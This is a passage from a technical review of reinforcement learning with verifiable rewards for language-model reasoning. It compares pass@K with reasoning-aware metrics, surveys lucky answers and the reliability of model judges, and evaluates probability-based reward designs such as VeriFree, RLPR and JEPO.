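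Making existing steps more likely can still produce a large gain. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 1,250 attempts, so it has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the model succeeds in 36% of single attempts. On a 40-step solution, the base model would need about 1.6 million attempts on average, and the trained model about eight. No practical value of K would show that the base model could solve that problem, so the same improvement in each step would look like a new ability.

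### Separating sound solutions from luck

More attempts also give luck more chances. On the AIME, with its 1,000 possible answers, blind guessing would hit the right one at least once on 12% of problems with 128 attempts, and on 64% with 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved, meaning those it got right in under 5% of attempts. They counted the problems with at least one correct chain:

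| Benchmark | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6, plus one unclear | 4 of 6 |

On this evidence, the base models solved most of these problems with sound reasoning. But the AIME figures, where luck matters most, come from a handful of problems.

Wen and colleagues argue that luck explains much of the catching up. They propose CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. Suppose a model gives $G$ responses to a question, of which $C$ have a correct answer and $D$ have a correct answer with a correct chain. Then

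$$\text{pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}} \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that K randomly selected responses contain no success. In the earlier remainder example, three of the eight responses gave the right answer but only one derived it, so $G = 8$, $C = 3$ and $D = 1$.

| K | pass@K | CoT-Pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
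| 4 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

At K = 8 the two measures agree, because one sound solution among the eight is enough for both. CoT-Pass@K doesn't count lucky guesses, but it is still lenient at large K.

Wen and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, the model that results from training it with a GRPO-style method called DAPO. On pass@K they saw the same catching up as Yue and colleagues. On CoT-Pass@K the results depended on the benchmark:

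| Benchmark | Lead of the trained model on CoT-Pass@K |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 | Clear at every K up to 1,024 |
| MATH-500 and AMC23 | Small, because the base model soon finds sound solutions |
| Minerva | None |

Wen and colleagues can't tell whether the MATH-500 and AMC23 problems are easy for the base model or were in its training data. They attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch with DAPO's training questions, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

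AIME 2025 is the most informative of the five benchmarks because it appeared after Qwen2.5's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorised its answers. Even there, the base model sometimes got the right answer without deriving it. Asked for the area of a seven-sided figure, it added four areas that come to about 522 but wrote 588, the correct answer. In an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus, it wrongly assumed that the figure was a square, put the crossing point of the diagonals in the wrong place, and still arrived at the correct answer, 480. The lead on the two AIME contests is based on 60 problems in total and on a model's grading.

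### What happens to soundness during training

Wen and colleagues also repeated DAPO's training on Qwen2.5-32B, which took more than two weeks on 32 graphics processors. Their model reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, below the 50% or more that DAPO's developers reported. During training, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose from the earliest steps, as their theorem predicts for training questions. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024, which wasn't in the training set, also improved within 20 steps.

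The soundness of the reasoning rose more slowly than accuracy. Wen and colleagues looked separately at easier training questions, which the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps, the trained model answered most of these correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. An outcome reward does little to remove such flaws, because advantages are close to zero once almost every response to a question is correct.

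Other teams have found less improvement. Ding and colleagues, as described earlier, found that the flawed share of correct answers stayed near 30% throughout a training run. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning behind correct answers. Scores were higher on questions that the model being trained had found easy beforehand, and stayed low throughout training on a group of questions that the paper calls unlearnable. The three studies used different judges and different standards of soundness, so they don't establish whether soundness usually improves during RLVR. All three found that many correct answers still have flawed reasoning after training.

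### How reliable model judges are

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each chain of thought three times. They calculated CoT-Pass@K under three rules, accepting a chain if it was judged correct all three times, at least twice, or at least once. The trained model scored well on AIME even under the strictest rule.

Judging a chain several times helps against random errors. If a judge wrongly accepted 20% of unsound chains, and its errors were independent, it would accept an unsound chain three times in a row in only 0.8% of cases. But a model may well make the same mistake each time it judges the same text.

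Wen and colleagues also checked difficult cases by hand, mainly those where the base model reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning. The published cases confirm that lucky answers occur and that the judge can identify real errors in them, but they don't provide an error rate and show little about how often the judge rejects sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues add that at least one of the three rules classified every difficult case correctly. This result is weaker than it sounds, because whenever the three verdicts conflict, the strictest and most lenient rules give opposite results, so one of them must be right.

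Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found a systematic error in model judges that bears directly on lucky answers. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions, with instructions and examples explaining that such reasoning counts as flawed.

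All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. They also graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. When flawed reasoning led to a right answer, OpenAI's o1 detected the flaw only 25.2% of the time and GPT-5 51.6%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of the nine, at 83.4%. A group of 195 people detected 74.5% of the flaws in a set of easier problems and had solved 80.8% of such problems themselves.

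The models often solved the problem themselves, matched their answer to the solution's, and overlooked or justified the faulty steps. One solution used invented principles to assert, correctly, that a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks must contain 20 trucks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation that it didn't contain. In models whose internals they could inspect, Sun and colleagues replaced the representation of the correct answer with that of a wrong one. Many verdicts changed, which is evidence that the answer itself influenced the grade.

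This bias probably doesn't explain the lead that Wen and colleagues found. A judge that accepts too many lucky answers favours the model that produces more of them, which in their cases was the base model. But a judge that wrongly rejects sound chains could create a false lead. Suppose it rejects 40% of sound chains at random. A base model with one sound solution to a problem would lose credit 40% of the time, while a trained model with ten would almost never lose credit. Accepting a chain if any verdict is favourable reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if the judge consistently rejects sound chains written in the base model's style. The direction of the AIME result therefore seems more certain than its size.

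Judges also vary widely in quality. Mang and colleagues compared several with human experts using the F1 score, which combines the share of solutions flagged by a judge that are in fact flawed with the share of all flawed solutions that it flags. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model | 0.90 |
| Small model trained to grade against a marking scheme for each problem | 0.69 |
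| Qwen3-4B, given a list of common faults | 0.55 |
| Process reward model with 7 billion parameters | 0.38 |

The figure for Gemini comes from a separate evaluation, so only the other three are directly comparable. Wen and colleagues' judge was closer in size to the small models, but it had specialised training in reasoning, and nobody has scored it on this scale.

Disagreement about the marking scheme can't explain most of the errors models make when grading. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which covers solutions written by students, two human graders gave exactly the same mark 82% of the time and never disagreed severely. Leading models differed from the human marks much more often, and many of the differences were severe.

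### How common lucky answers are

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which predates reasoning models, manually checks problems on which only one sample had the right answer. The model had used a wrong method in 16% of these cases and made minor mistakes in another 16%. A further 8% were lucky answers to problems that required reading a graph. These rates apply to the model's least secure successes, since 90% of the problems it solved had more than one correct sample.

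In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions from Llama and Qwen models step by step. Lucky answers (correct answers reached through flawed reasoning) became more common as the problems got harder. Training in mathematics mattered more than size. On AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math gave lucky answers at a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors.

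Wang and colleagues also compared pass@K with a method that samples many answers and uses a reward model to select one. When only final answers were graded, pass@K was far higher, which suggests that the model produced many good solutions that the reward model failed to select. The gap shrank considerably when people checked the reasoning, so many of those apparently good solutions had reached the right answer by luck. None of the models in this study wrote the long chains of thought typical of reasoning models.

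Mang and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-4B, a model trained with outcome rewards, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the model produced a correct answer to about 58% of the problems but a sound solution to only 26.7%, so more than half of the problems it appeared to solve had only lucky answers. The share with sound solutions had nearly stopped growing by 64 attempts, while the share with correct answers kept rising.

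The same team trained another copy of the base model, rewarding it for following a marking scheme specific to each problem. This copy found a sound solution to 62.6% of the AIME problems within 1,024 attempts. Miracle Steps fell from 175 cases to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed working. The number of sound solutions a trained model can reach therefore depends on more than the starting model. But the marking schemes came from Gemini, a stronger model, so the training also passed on some of its knowledge. Gemini also judged the results, though a manual check found no sign that it favoured the team's method.

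Larger models also give lucky answers. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had turned out to be flawed, and put them to four leading models of 2025:

| Model | Flawed solutions among correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 |

Because the team chose questions that invite lucky answers, these rates are likely to be well above those on ordinary problems.

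### Which errors training removes

Pass@K doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a model stops making. Fan divides single-sample errors into four layers by what would correct them. The first layer depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The measurements below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500, before and after 150 steps of GRPO.

| Source of error | Before | After |
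|---|---|---|
| Randomness, which lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 removes | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Remaining errors that a majority vote over 16 samples removes | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Correct answer among the 16 samples but in the minority | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer in none of the 16 samples | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| **Total error of one sample at temperature 1.0** | **61.2%** | **48.6%** |

Training raised accuracy at temperature 1.0 from 0.388 to 0.514, but the whole gain came from removing errors that a lower temperature or a majority vote could have removed without an answer key. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the untrained model's accuracy to 0.515. Pass@16, the share of problems the model answers correctly at least once in 16 attempts, stayed at 0.836 after training.

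Fan's account of sharpening predicts the growth in errors where the correct answer is in the minority, but the growth is small, at 1.2 points, or six of 500 problems. Results on other benchmarks also fit this account. Pass@16 fell from 0.567 to 0.537 on a harder set of competition problems, and pass@4 fell from 0.894 to 0.868 on GSM8K. All these figures count lucky answers as correct, so they can't show whether the model's reasoning became sounder.

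Fan traced most of the improvement in two other models to simpler changes than sharpening or reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 9.4% to 63.4% on MATH-500 in 25 steps, mostly because it stopped repeating the question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long chains of thought, gained between 1.0 and 5.5 points, mainly because it learned to finish within the length limit. When Fan forced both the original and trained versions to answer at that limit, the trained version's lead shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points.

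### Longer training runs

Some teams have reported that longer or broader training does improve pass@K. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, which found significant improvements for K up to 1,024, with a particularly persistent lead on a recent coding benchmark. They also cite ProRL, which found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, along with some losses in pass@K. The ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before the model had explored much.

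Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, put this to a wider test by comparing 20 released models with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of thought. Yang sampled eight answers per problem under fixed limits on length and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the change from completing more or fewer answers within the limit.
- Reliability is the change in how often completed answers are right.
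- Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model completed eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's score on problems where the roles were reversed.

Subtracting the reverse cases matters because eight attempts can miss a solution by chance.

Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. The starting models could often solve the same problems with more tokens. On the problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68%, while the starting models scored 44% under that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens. A model that writes less can therefore appear to reason better when models are compared under a short limit.

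When each model was held to the length limit from its own training, the average gain on physics problems was 2.6 points from reliability, 1.7 from finishing and 0.3 from reach. Across four sets of physics and mathematics problems, the gain from reach never exceeded 2.1 points. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and found that just five were real additions to what the starting model could solve. In most of the other cases, the starting model found the answer with more samples, the trained model didn't repeat its success, or the two models' answers differed only in form.

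Yang also looked for the decisive step in solutions to problems that the trained model got right more often than the starting model. In 26 such cases, language-model readers found that the starting model had written the same step in at least one of its samples. In 17 of these, it had written the step even in wrong solutions but failed to carry it through. This fits the 20-step example above, in which training makes steps the model could already produce more reliable.

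Training steps and reach were only weakly correlated (0.13), counting only problems that the winning model solved in at least half its attempts. But ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps, accounted for two of the five real additions. Its result also depends on how unfinished answers are counted. Yang counts a problem as beyond the starting model only if all eight attempts finished. If unfinished attempts counted as failures, ProRL v2's reach would rise to 6.7 points. Yang calculated this for 16 of the 20 models, and none of the others exceeded 2 points. Part of the dispute over long training runs is therefore about whether a model could have solved a problem if it had had room to finish its answer.

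Eight samples are far fewer than the hundreds at which Yue and colleagues saw the base models overtake the trained ones. Yang's main physics set also left out problems that an 8-billion-parameter model never solved, which limits what it can show about the range of problems a model can solve. However, a harder set without that filter gave a similar result.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement over AIME comes mostly from the metric. Yue et al. and Wen et al. both compared DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model with its base model, and both found that the base model catches up when only the final answer has to be correct. It doesn't catch up when the reasoning must also pass the judge.

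Lucky guessing is a poor explanation for the results on code. Yue and colleagues found that base models also caught up on three programming benchmarks, where a solution must pass a set of tests and a guess almost never does. AceReason-Nemotron's developers also used pass@K when they reported a lasting lead on code, so the metric can't explain why the two studies disagree. The studies used different models, training data and test problems, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

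The choice of tasks matters, as the contrast between AIME and Minerva shows. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) examines this with artificial logic problems. A program counts a solution only if both the reasoning and the answer match the reference, so no model judge is needed. The tests cover 60 combinations of reasoning depth and complexity, with K up to 128. Training can raise the number of problems solved for some combinations and lower it for others, so an average may hide both changes. The order of the training questions may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned sequence can take a model beyond the reasoning capacity of its base model, which would fit Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that easy questions help a model learn to solve hard ones.

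The evidence on model size is weaker. In Yang's comparison, four of the five trained models with at least 7 billion parameters had a reach of about 1 point on physics, more than any smaller trained model. Some of this reach came from the form of the answers, since the largest model's reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 under a more lenient grader. The comparisons of base and trained versions included no models with more than 32 billion parameters, so the results don't set a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to the largest models.

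## Training experiments that reward the probability of the correct answer

An outcome reward needs a program that can recognise a correct answer. Such programs work well for whole numbers but badly for written answers on subjects such as contract law. Since 2025, several teams have instead based the reward on the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Their main aim was to extend reinforcement learning to subjects without reliable checkers, but the change also affects guessing. A vague chain of thought should leave the model less sure of the right answer than a sound one would, and so earn a lower reward.

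### Replacing the check with a probability

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced a simple version called VeriFree. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and the program discards the answer.
2. The program inserts the reference answer in its place.
3. One pass through the network gives the probability of each token of the reference answer. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole answer, which is the reward.
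4. The update makes a chain of thought more likely if its reward beats the average for the other chains on the same question. It also trains the model to write the reference answer after each chain, with a weight equal to the reward.

Suppose that after a chain of thought $z$ the model has probability $\pi(a^* \mid z)$ of giving the reference answer $a^*$. If the model sampled an answer $a$ and a program marked it 1 or 0, the average mark would be that same probability. Averaging over chains gives

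$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \mid z}\big[\mathbf{1}\{a = a^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(a^* \mid z)\big]$$

The left side is the expected outcome reward and the right side is the expected VeriFree reward. In the remainder example, the vague working left a probability of 0.25 on the correct option. With an outcome reward, that working receives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives it 0.25 every time, so the variance of its reward falls from 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19 to zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that the estimated update never has higher variance with VeriFree than with an outcome reward. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the same when the update subtracts the average reward of the other responses.

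VeriFree therefore removes the luck in sampling the final answer, but it doesn't change which chains of thought get higher rewards on average. The theoretical problems with outcome rewards remain, so a model can still be rewarded for recalling an answer or for using a false rule that happens to fit the training questions. VeriFree also can't remove luck from a guess made inside the chain of thought. If vague reasoning ends with "so it must be A" and A is correct, the probability of A is close to 1 and the guess gets nearly the full reward.

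The equality also assumes that only one string of text counts as correct. If the reference answer is 8/5 and the reasoning leads to 1.6, the reward may be low even though the answer is right. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, results improved slightly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, concludes that VeriFree avoids the wrong answers that a model-based checker accepts but, like exact matching, misses right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes measuring how likely the model is to produce the reference answer given the answer it wrote, so 1.6 could earn credit when the reference answer is 8/5.

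Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model checking their answers. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across 14 subject areas.

| Parameters | Before training | Model-based checker | VeriFree |
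|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

On SuperGPQA, a harder test, VeriFree led by 0.3 to 0.9 points. These small leads can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the comparison runs used a different variant of the training algorithm and added penalties for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length. The result does show that a model can be trained on short answers without a checker with almost no loss in accuracy.

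### What the logarithm changes

Other designs reward the logarithm of the probability. Suppose a model assigns the reference answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.0005 after three different chains of thought for the same question. Each advantage below is the reward for one chain minus the average reward for all three.

| Probability | Advantage with probability reward | Logarithm | Advantage with logarithmic reward |
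|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.32 | −0.69 | +3.07 |
| 0.05 | −0.13 | −3.00 | +0.77 |
| 0.0005 | −0.18 | −7.60 | −3.84 |

When the reward is the plain probability, the two weaker chains get almost the same advantage, although one makes the answer 100 times more likely than the other. Using the logarithm instead makes the gap between their advantages twice the gap between the top two, and training then encourages the middle chain rather than discouraging it. A logarithmic reward can therefore guide a model on questions it almost never gets right. It also penalises a chain very heavily for nearly ruling out the correct answer.

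This penalty can favour chains that avoid very low probabilities over chains that succeed more often. Suppose one chain gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. On average they succeed 45% of the time, but their logarithms average −3.51. Two chains that each give it 0.1 succeed only 10% of the time, yet their logarithms average −2.30, so they get a higher reward. Fan found that a different quantity, the logarithm of the *average* probability over all chains, neither sharpens nor spreads probability. The average of the logarithms is never higher than that quantity.

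Tang and colleagues designed JEPO to narrow this gap. It averages the probabilities across a group of chains before taking the logarithm, which gives −0.80 for the pair at 0.9 and 0.001. On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, JEPO roughly matched an outcome reward in tests of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It did slightly better with the 70-billion-parameter version, reaching about 70%.

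A second difference is how much weight the methods give to the part of the update that trains the model to write the reference answer. VeriFree gives it little weight after a poor chain, whereas the logarithmic methods in their basic form give it full weight after every chain. Zhou and colleagues hypothesise that full weight would make the answer depend less on the working. For example, if a chain ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6, full weight would train the model to write 6 after reasoning that led to 7. Tang and colleagues similarly worry that a large weight encourages the model to memorise the answer regardless of the chain. On short mathematical answers, they got the best results with a weight between 0 and 0.01.

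### RLPR's three changes

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, kept the plain probability but changed the calculation in three ways.

RLPR takes the mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the mean is 0.537. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only to 0.55. With the mean, one unexpected synonym no longer pulls the reward close to zero, and longer answers become usable.

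However, the mean no longer equals an outcome reward. Suppose the correct answer is −12 and the reasoning leads to 12. The minus sign might have a probability of 0.01 and the two digits 0.95 each, so the reasoning would earn a reward of 0.64 despite reaching the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues consider this partial credit useful because 199 is generally a better answer than 1 when the reference is 200. But a serious error in the reasoning can still produce a close answer, and a slip at the end can put the answer far off.

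**Subtracting the score without reasoning.** RLPR also calculates the same mean with no chain of thought, $r'$, and subtracts it from the score with reasoning, $r$. It then clips the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\hat r = \text{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1)$$

This reward is meant to credit only what the reasoning adds. On the remainder question, it gives the same results as the earlier reward for a rise in confidence, with 0.73 for the derivation and 0 for both the vague working and recall.

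Under GRPO, this subtraction can change the advantages only through the clipping. The score without reasoning depends only on the question and the reference answer, so it is the same for every response in a group. Without clipping, subtracting it from every reward lowers the group's average by the same amount and leaves every advantage unchanged. Suppose the score without reasoning is 0.40 and four chains of thought give the scores below (the advantages again omit the division by $\sigma$).

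| Score with reasoning | Advantage without subtraction | Reward after subtraction and clipping | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.45 | 0.50 | +0.35 |
| 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.30 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.10 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.15 |

Clipping removes the difference between the two harmful chains. It also turns the second chain's advantage slightly negative, even though that chain raised the score.

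Clipping gives some protection against rewarding recall. Suppose the score without reasoning is 0.98, and three chains keep it there while a fourth lowers it to 0.40. The three chains that preserve the remembered answer get higher raw rewards than the fourth. After clipping, all four earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The protection is weaker for half-remembered answers. If a model starts at 0.60, a chain that only helps it recall the answer and a chain that derives the answer can both reach 0.98 and earn 0.38.

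**Filtering out uninformative questions.** A model learns little from questions on which all its responses score about the same. RLPR drops questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, using a threshold that follows a moving average during training.

Yu and colleagues removed each change in turn and tested the resulting models on TheoremQA, which asks for applications of theorems, and on Minerva:

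| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Full RLPR | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| No subtraction | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| No filtering | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Product instead of mean | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Averaging matters most, since with the product the model finished below its untrained scores of 41.4% and 37.6%. The subtraction seems to add 2 to 3 points. Under GRPO, that gain would have to come from the clipping, its effect on the filter or chance differences between runs, so it isn't good evidence that RLPR rewards what the reasoning contributes.

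### What RLPR gained, and against what

For the main comparison, Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward, rule-based checker | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 52.6% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.6% | 38.5% | – | 42.3% |
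| Gemma-2-2B | 19.9% | 25.3% | – | 26.0% |

RLPR beat the outcome reward by 1.0 point on Qwen, 3.8 on Llama and 0.7 on Gemma. On Qwen, it also beat the 52.0% average of a model trained with a separate checker model.

The rule-based checker was a weak baseline on general questions. People marked the answers to 50 questions from a general dataset and 50 from a mathematical one, and Yu and colleagues measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. On the general questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, mainly because it rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. The checker model scored 0.69, and RLPR's reward about 0.90. On mathematics, the rule-based checker scored 0.95, which left little to improve. Adding RLPR's reward to the rule-based one on mathematical training data raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8%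 but lowered it on Minerva from 50.0% to 49.0%. Much of RLPR's lead therefore probably comes from marking answers more accurately. The human markers judged only whether answers were correct, so the test doesn't show whether the reward also ranks sound reasoning above unsound reasoning.

RLPR's lead over VeriFree also depends on the test. *DARL* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two Qwen models on seven further benchmarks of logic puzzles, programming and writing, and VeriFree averaged 43.6% to RLPR's 37.0%. *Checking the Checkers* adds that the same method gets different scores in different papers because the papers use different graders.

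Huang and colleagues argue that methods that reward the probability of the correct answer fit the wording of the reference answer too closely. Their own method, DARL, adds a small bonus when the model's answer differs from the reference, if the model's scores for the two are close. DARL averaged 51.3% on six reasoning benchmarks, against 50.0% for RLPR. Nearly all of that gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where DARL scored 23.3% and RLPR 16.3%. DARL averaged 46.5% on seven other benchmarks, but the bonus doesn't explain its whole lead over RLPR there. On English logic puzzles, DARL scored 43.9% and RLPR 31.9%, but Huang and colleagues' own run without the bonus scored 42.4%.

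### Three rewards compared on short answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards using one training algorithm. The team, mostly at Meta, trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and the larger DeepScaleR, two sets of mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. The first figure in each cell is accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token, and the second is accuracy when it samples.

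| Model and data | Outcome | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

When the model picks the most likely token at each step, the three rewards give similar results. The probability reward leads the outcome reward in all four comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. These runs used 32 chains of thought per question. In runs with four chains, the outcome reward beat the log-probability reward in three of the four comparisons.

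The models differ when their answers are sampled. Those trained on log-probability lose 9 to 14 points, because they leave some probability on several plausible answers and sampling sometimes picks a less likely one. Spreading probability this way improves their perplexity, which measures how surprising the reference answers are to the model. A perplexity of 1 means no surprise, and 10 corresponds to an average probability of about one in ten per token. On DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward lowered Qwen's perplexity from 13.1 to 1.8, while the outcome reward raised it to 34.9. Outcome training made the model right more often but also more certain of its wrong answers, as Fan's account of sharpening would predict. The logarithm discourages confident errors because, like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

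Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained models to answer without a chain of thought. Qwen then scored 18.3% on MATH, compared with about 56% with each of the three rewards. Writing something before the answer clearly helps on these problems, though the comparison can't show whether the steps are sound.

### Where the chain of thought disappears

For questions without a checker, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used mathematical proofs and Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with mostly long answers. They measured perplexity on the reference answers, but a model can lower this perplexity without producing a valid proof. Each table cell gives the perplexity, then the average chain-of-thought length in tokens. A length of 5 means only the formatting is left.

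| Model and data | Before training | Trained without reasoning | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 / 474 | 3.04 / 5 | 3.62 / 470 | 3.04 / 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 / 226 | 2.77 / 5 | 3.27 / 225 | 2.77 / 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 / 134 | 2.56 / 5 | 4.84 / 59 | 2.56 / 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 / 84 | 2.44 / 5 | 3.66 / 17 | 2.44 / 17 |

Plain probability fails as a reward for proofs because the probability of reproducing a long text exactly is almost zero. At a perplexity of 3.62, a 200-token proof has a probability of roughly 1 in $10^{112}$. Every reasoning chain therefore gets a reward near zero, and the rewards differ too little to train on.

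The log-probability reward lowers perplexity, but only to the level of a model trained without reasoning, and it does so by nearly eliminating the chain of thought. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested RLPR's average token probability without the subtraction or the filter, and it had the same effect, leaving chains of 9 to 15 tokens. JEPO left chains of 14 to 34 tokens.

On short-answer mathematics, log-probability rewards also shorten the chain of thought at first, but it later grows back. Qwen's chains on MATH averaged 222 tokens before training and 381 at the end. On DeepScaleR, both models ended with longer chains under the log-probability reward than under the outcome reward.

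To explain the initial drop, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 questions from the untrained Llama model. For both proofs and MATH, the log-probability of the reference answer tended to be lower after longer chains than after shorter chains for the same question. Training compares chains for the same question, so it favoured the shorter ones. The plain probability of the reference answer on MATH did not show this pattern. On proofs, the untrained model predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after its own chain of thought.

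Preserving the chain of thought didn't make it useful. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for short chains both preserved length but worsened the predictions. The team then tried teaching the model to predict answers that follow a chain of thought before starting the reward training. Chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the results only matched training without reasoning.

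More training might change this. When Tang and colleagues trained roughly ten times as long, with larger batches, the JEPO model eventually predicted held-out proofs better than a model trained without reasoning. Without the part of the update that imitates the reference proof, the JEPO model stopped improving at a worse level. The researchers measured only how well the model predicted the reference proofs, not whether the proofs it writes itself are valid.

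The length and form of the answer are likely causes of the different outcomes on short and long answers. The checker can't be the cause, because the log-probability reward doesn't use one in either case. A model has to do its working before it gives a number, but it can work through a proof while writing it. A model that loses its chain of thought before a proof may therefore still be reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues similarly suggest that a long answer gives the network time to reason internally, and they propose testing datasets with answers of intermediate length. They also consider that useful long chains may take longer to learn.

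Rewarding the probability of the correct answer supports a chain of thought only as far as the chain helps predict the reference text. Outcome rewards have the same limitation. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks such as assigning labels that are matters of judgement. Response length collapsed after about 70 steps, because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward as reasoning first. A long chain doesn't prove that the reasoning is useful. Llama kept writing 470-token chains before its proofs under the probability reward, but only because the reward taught it almost nothing.

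### What better accuracy shows about the reasoning

Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro and the average probability of the reference answer rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.82. They call this probability a good proxy for reasoning ability, but the correlation is with accuracy, and a model could also raise both figures by memorising more answers or becoming more confident in familiar ones.

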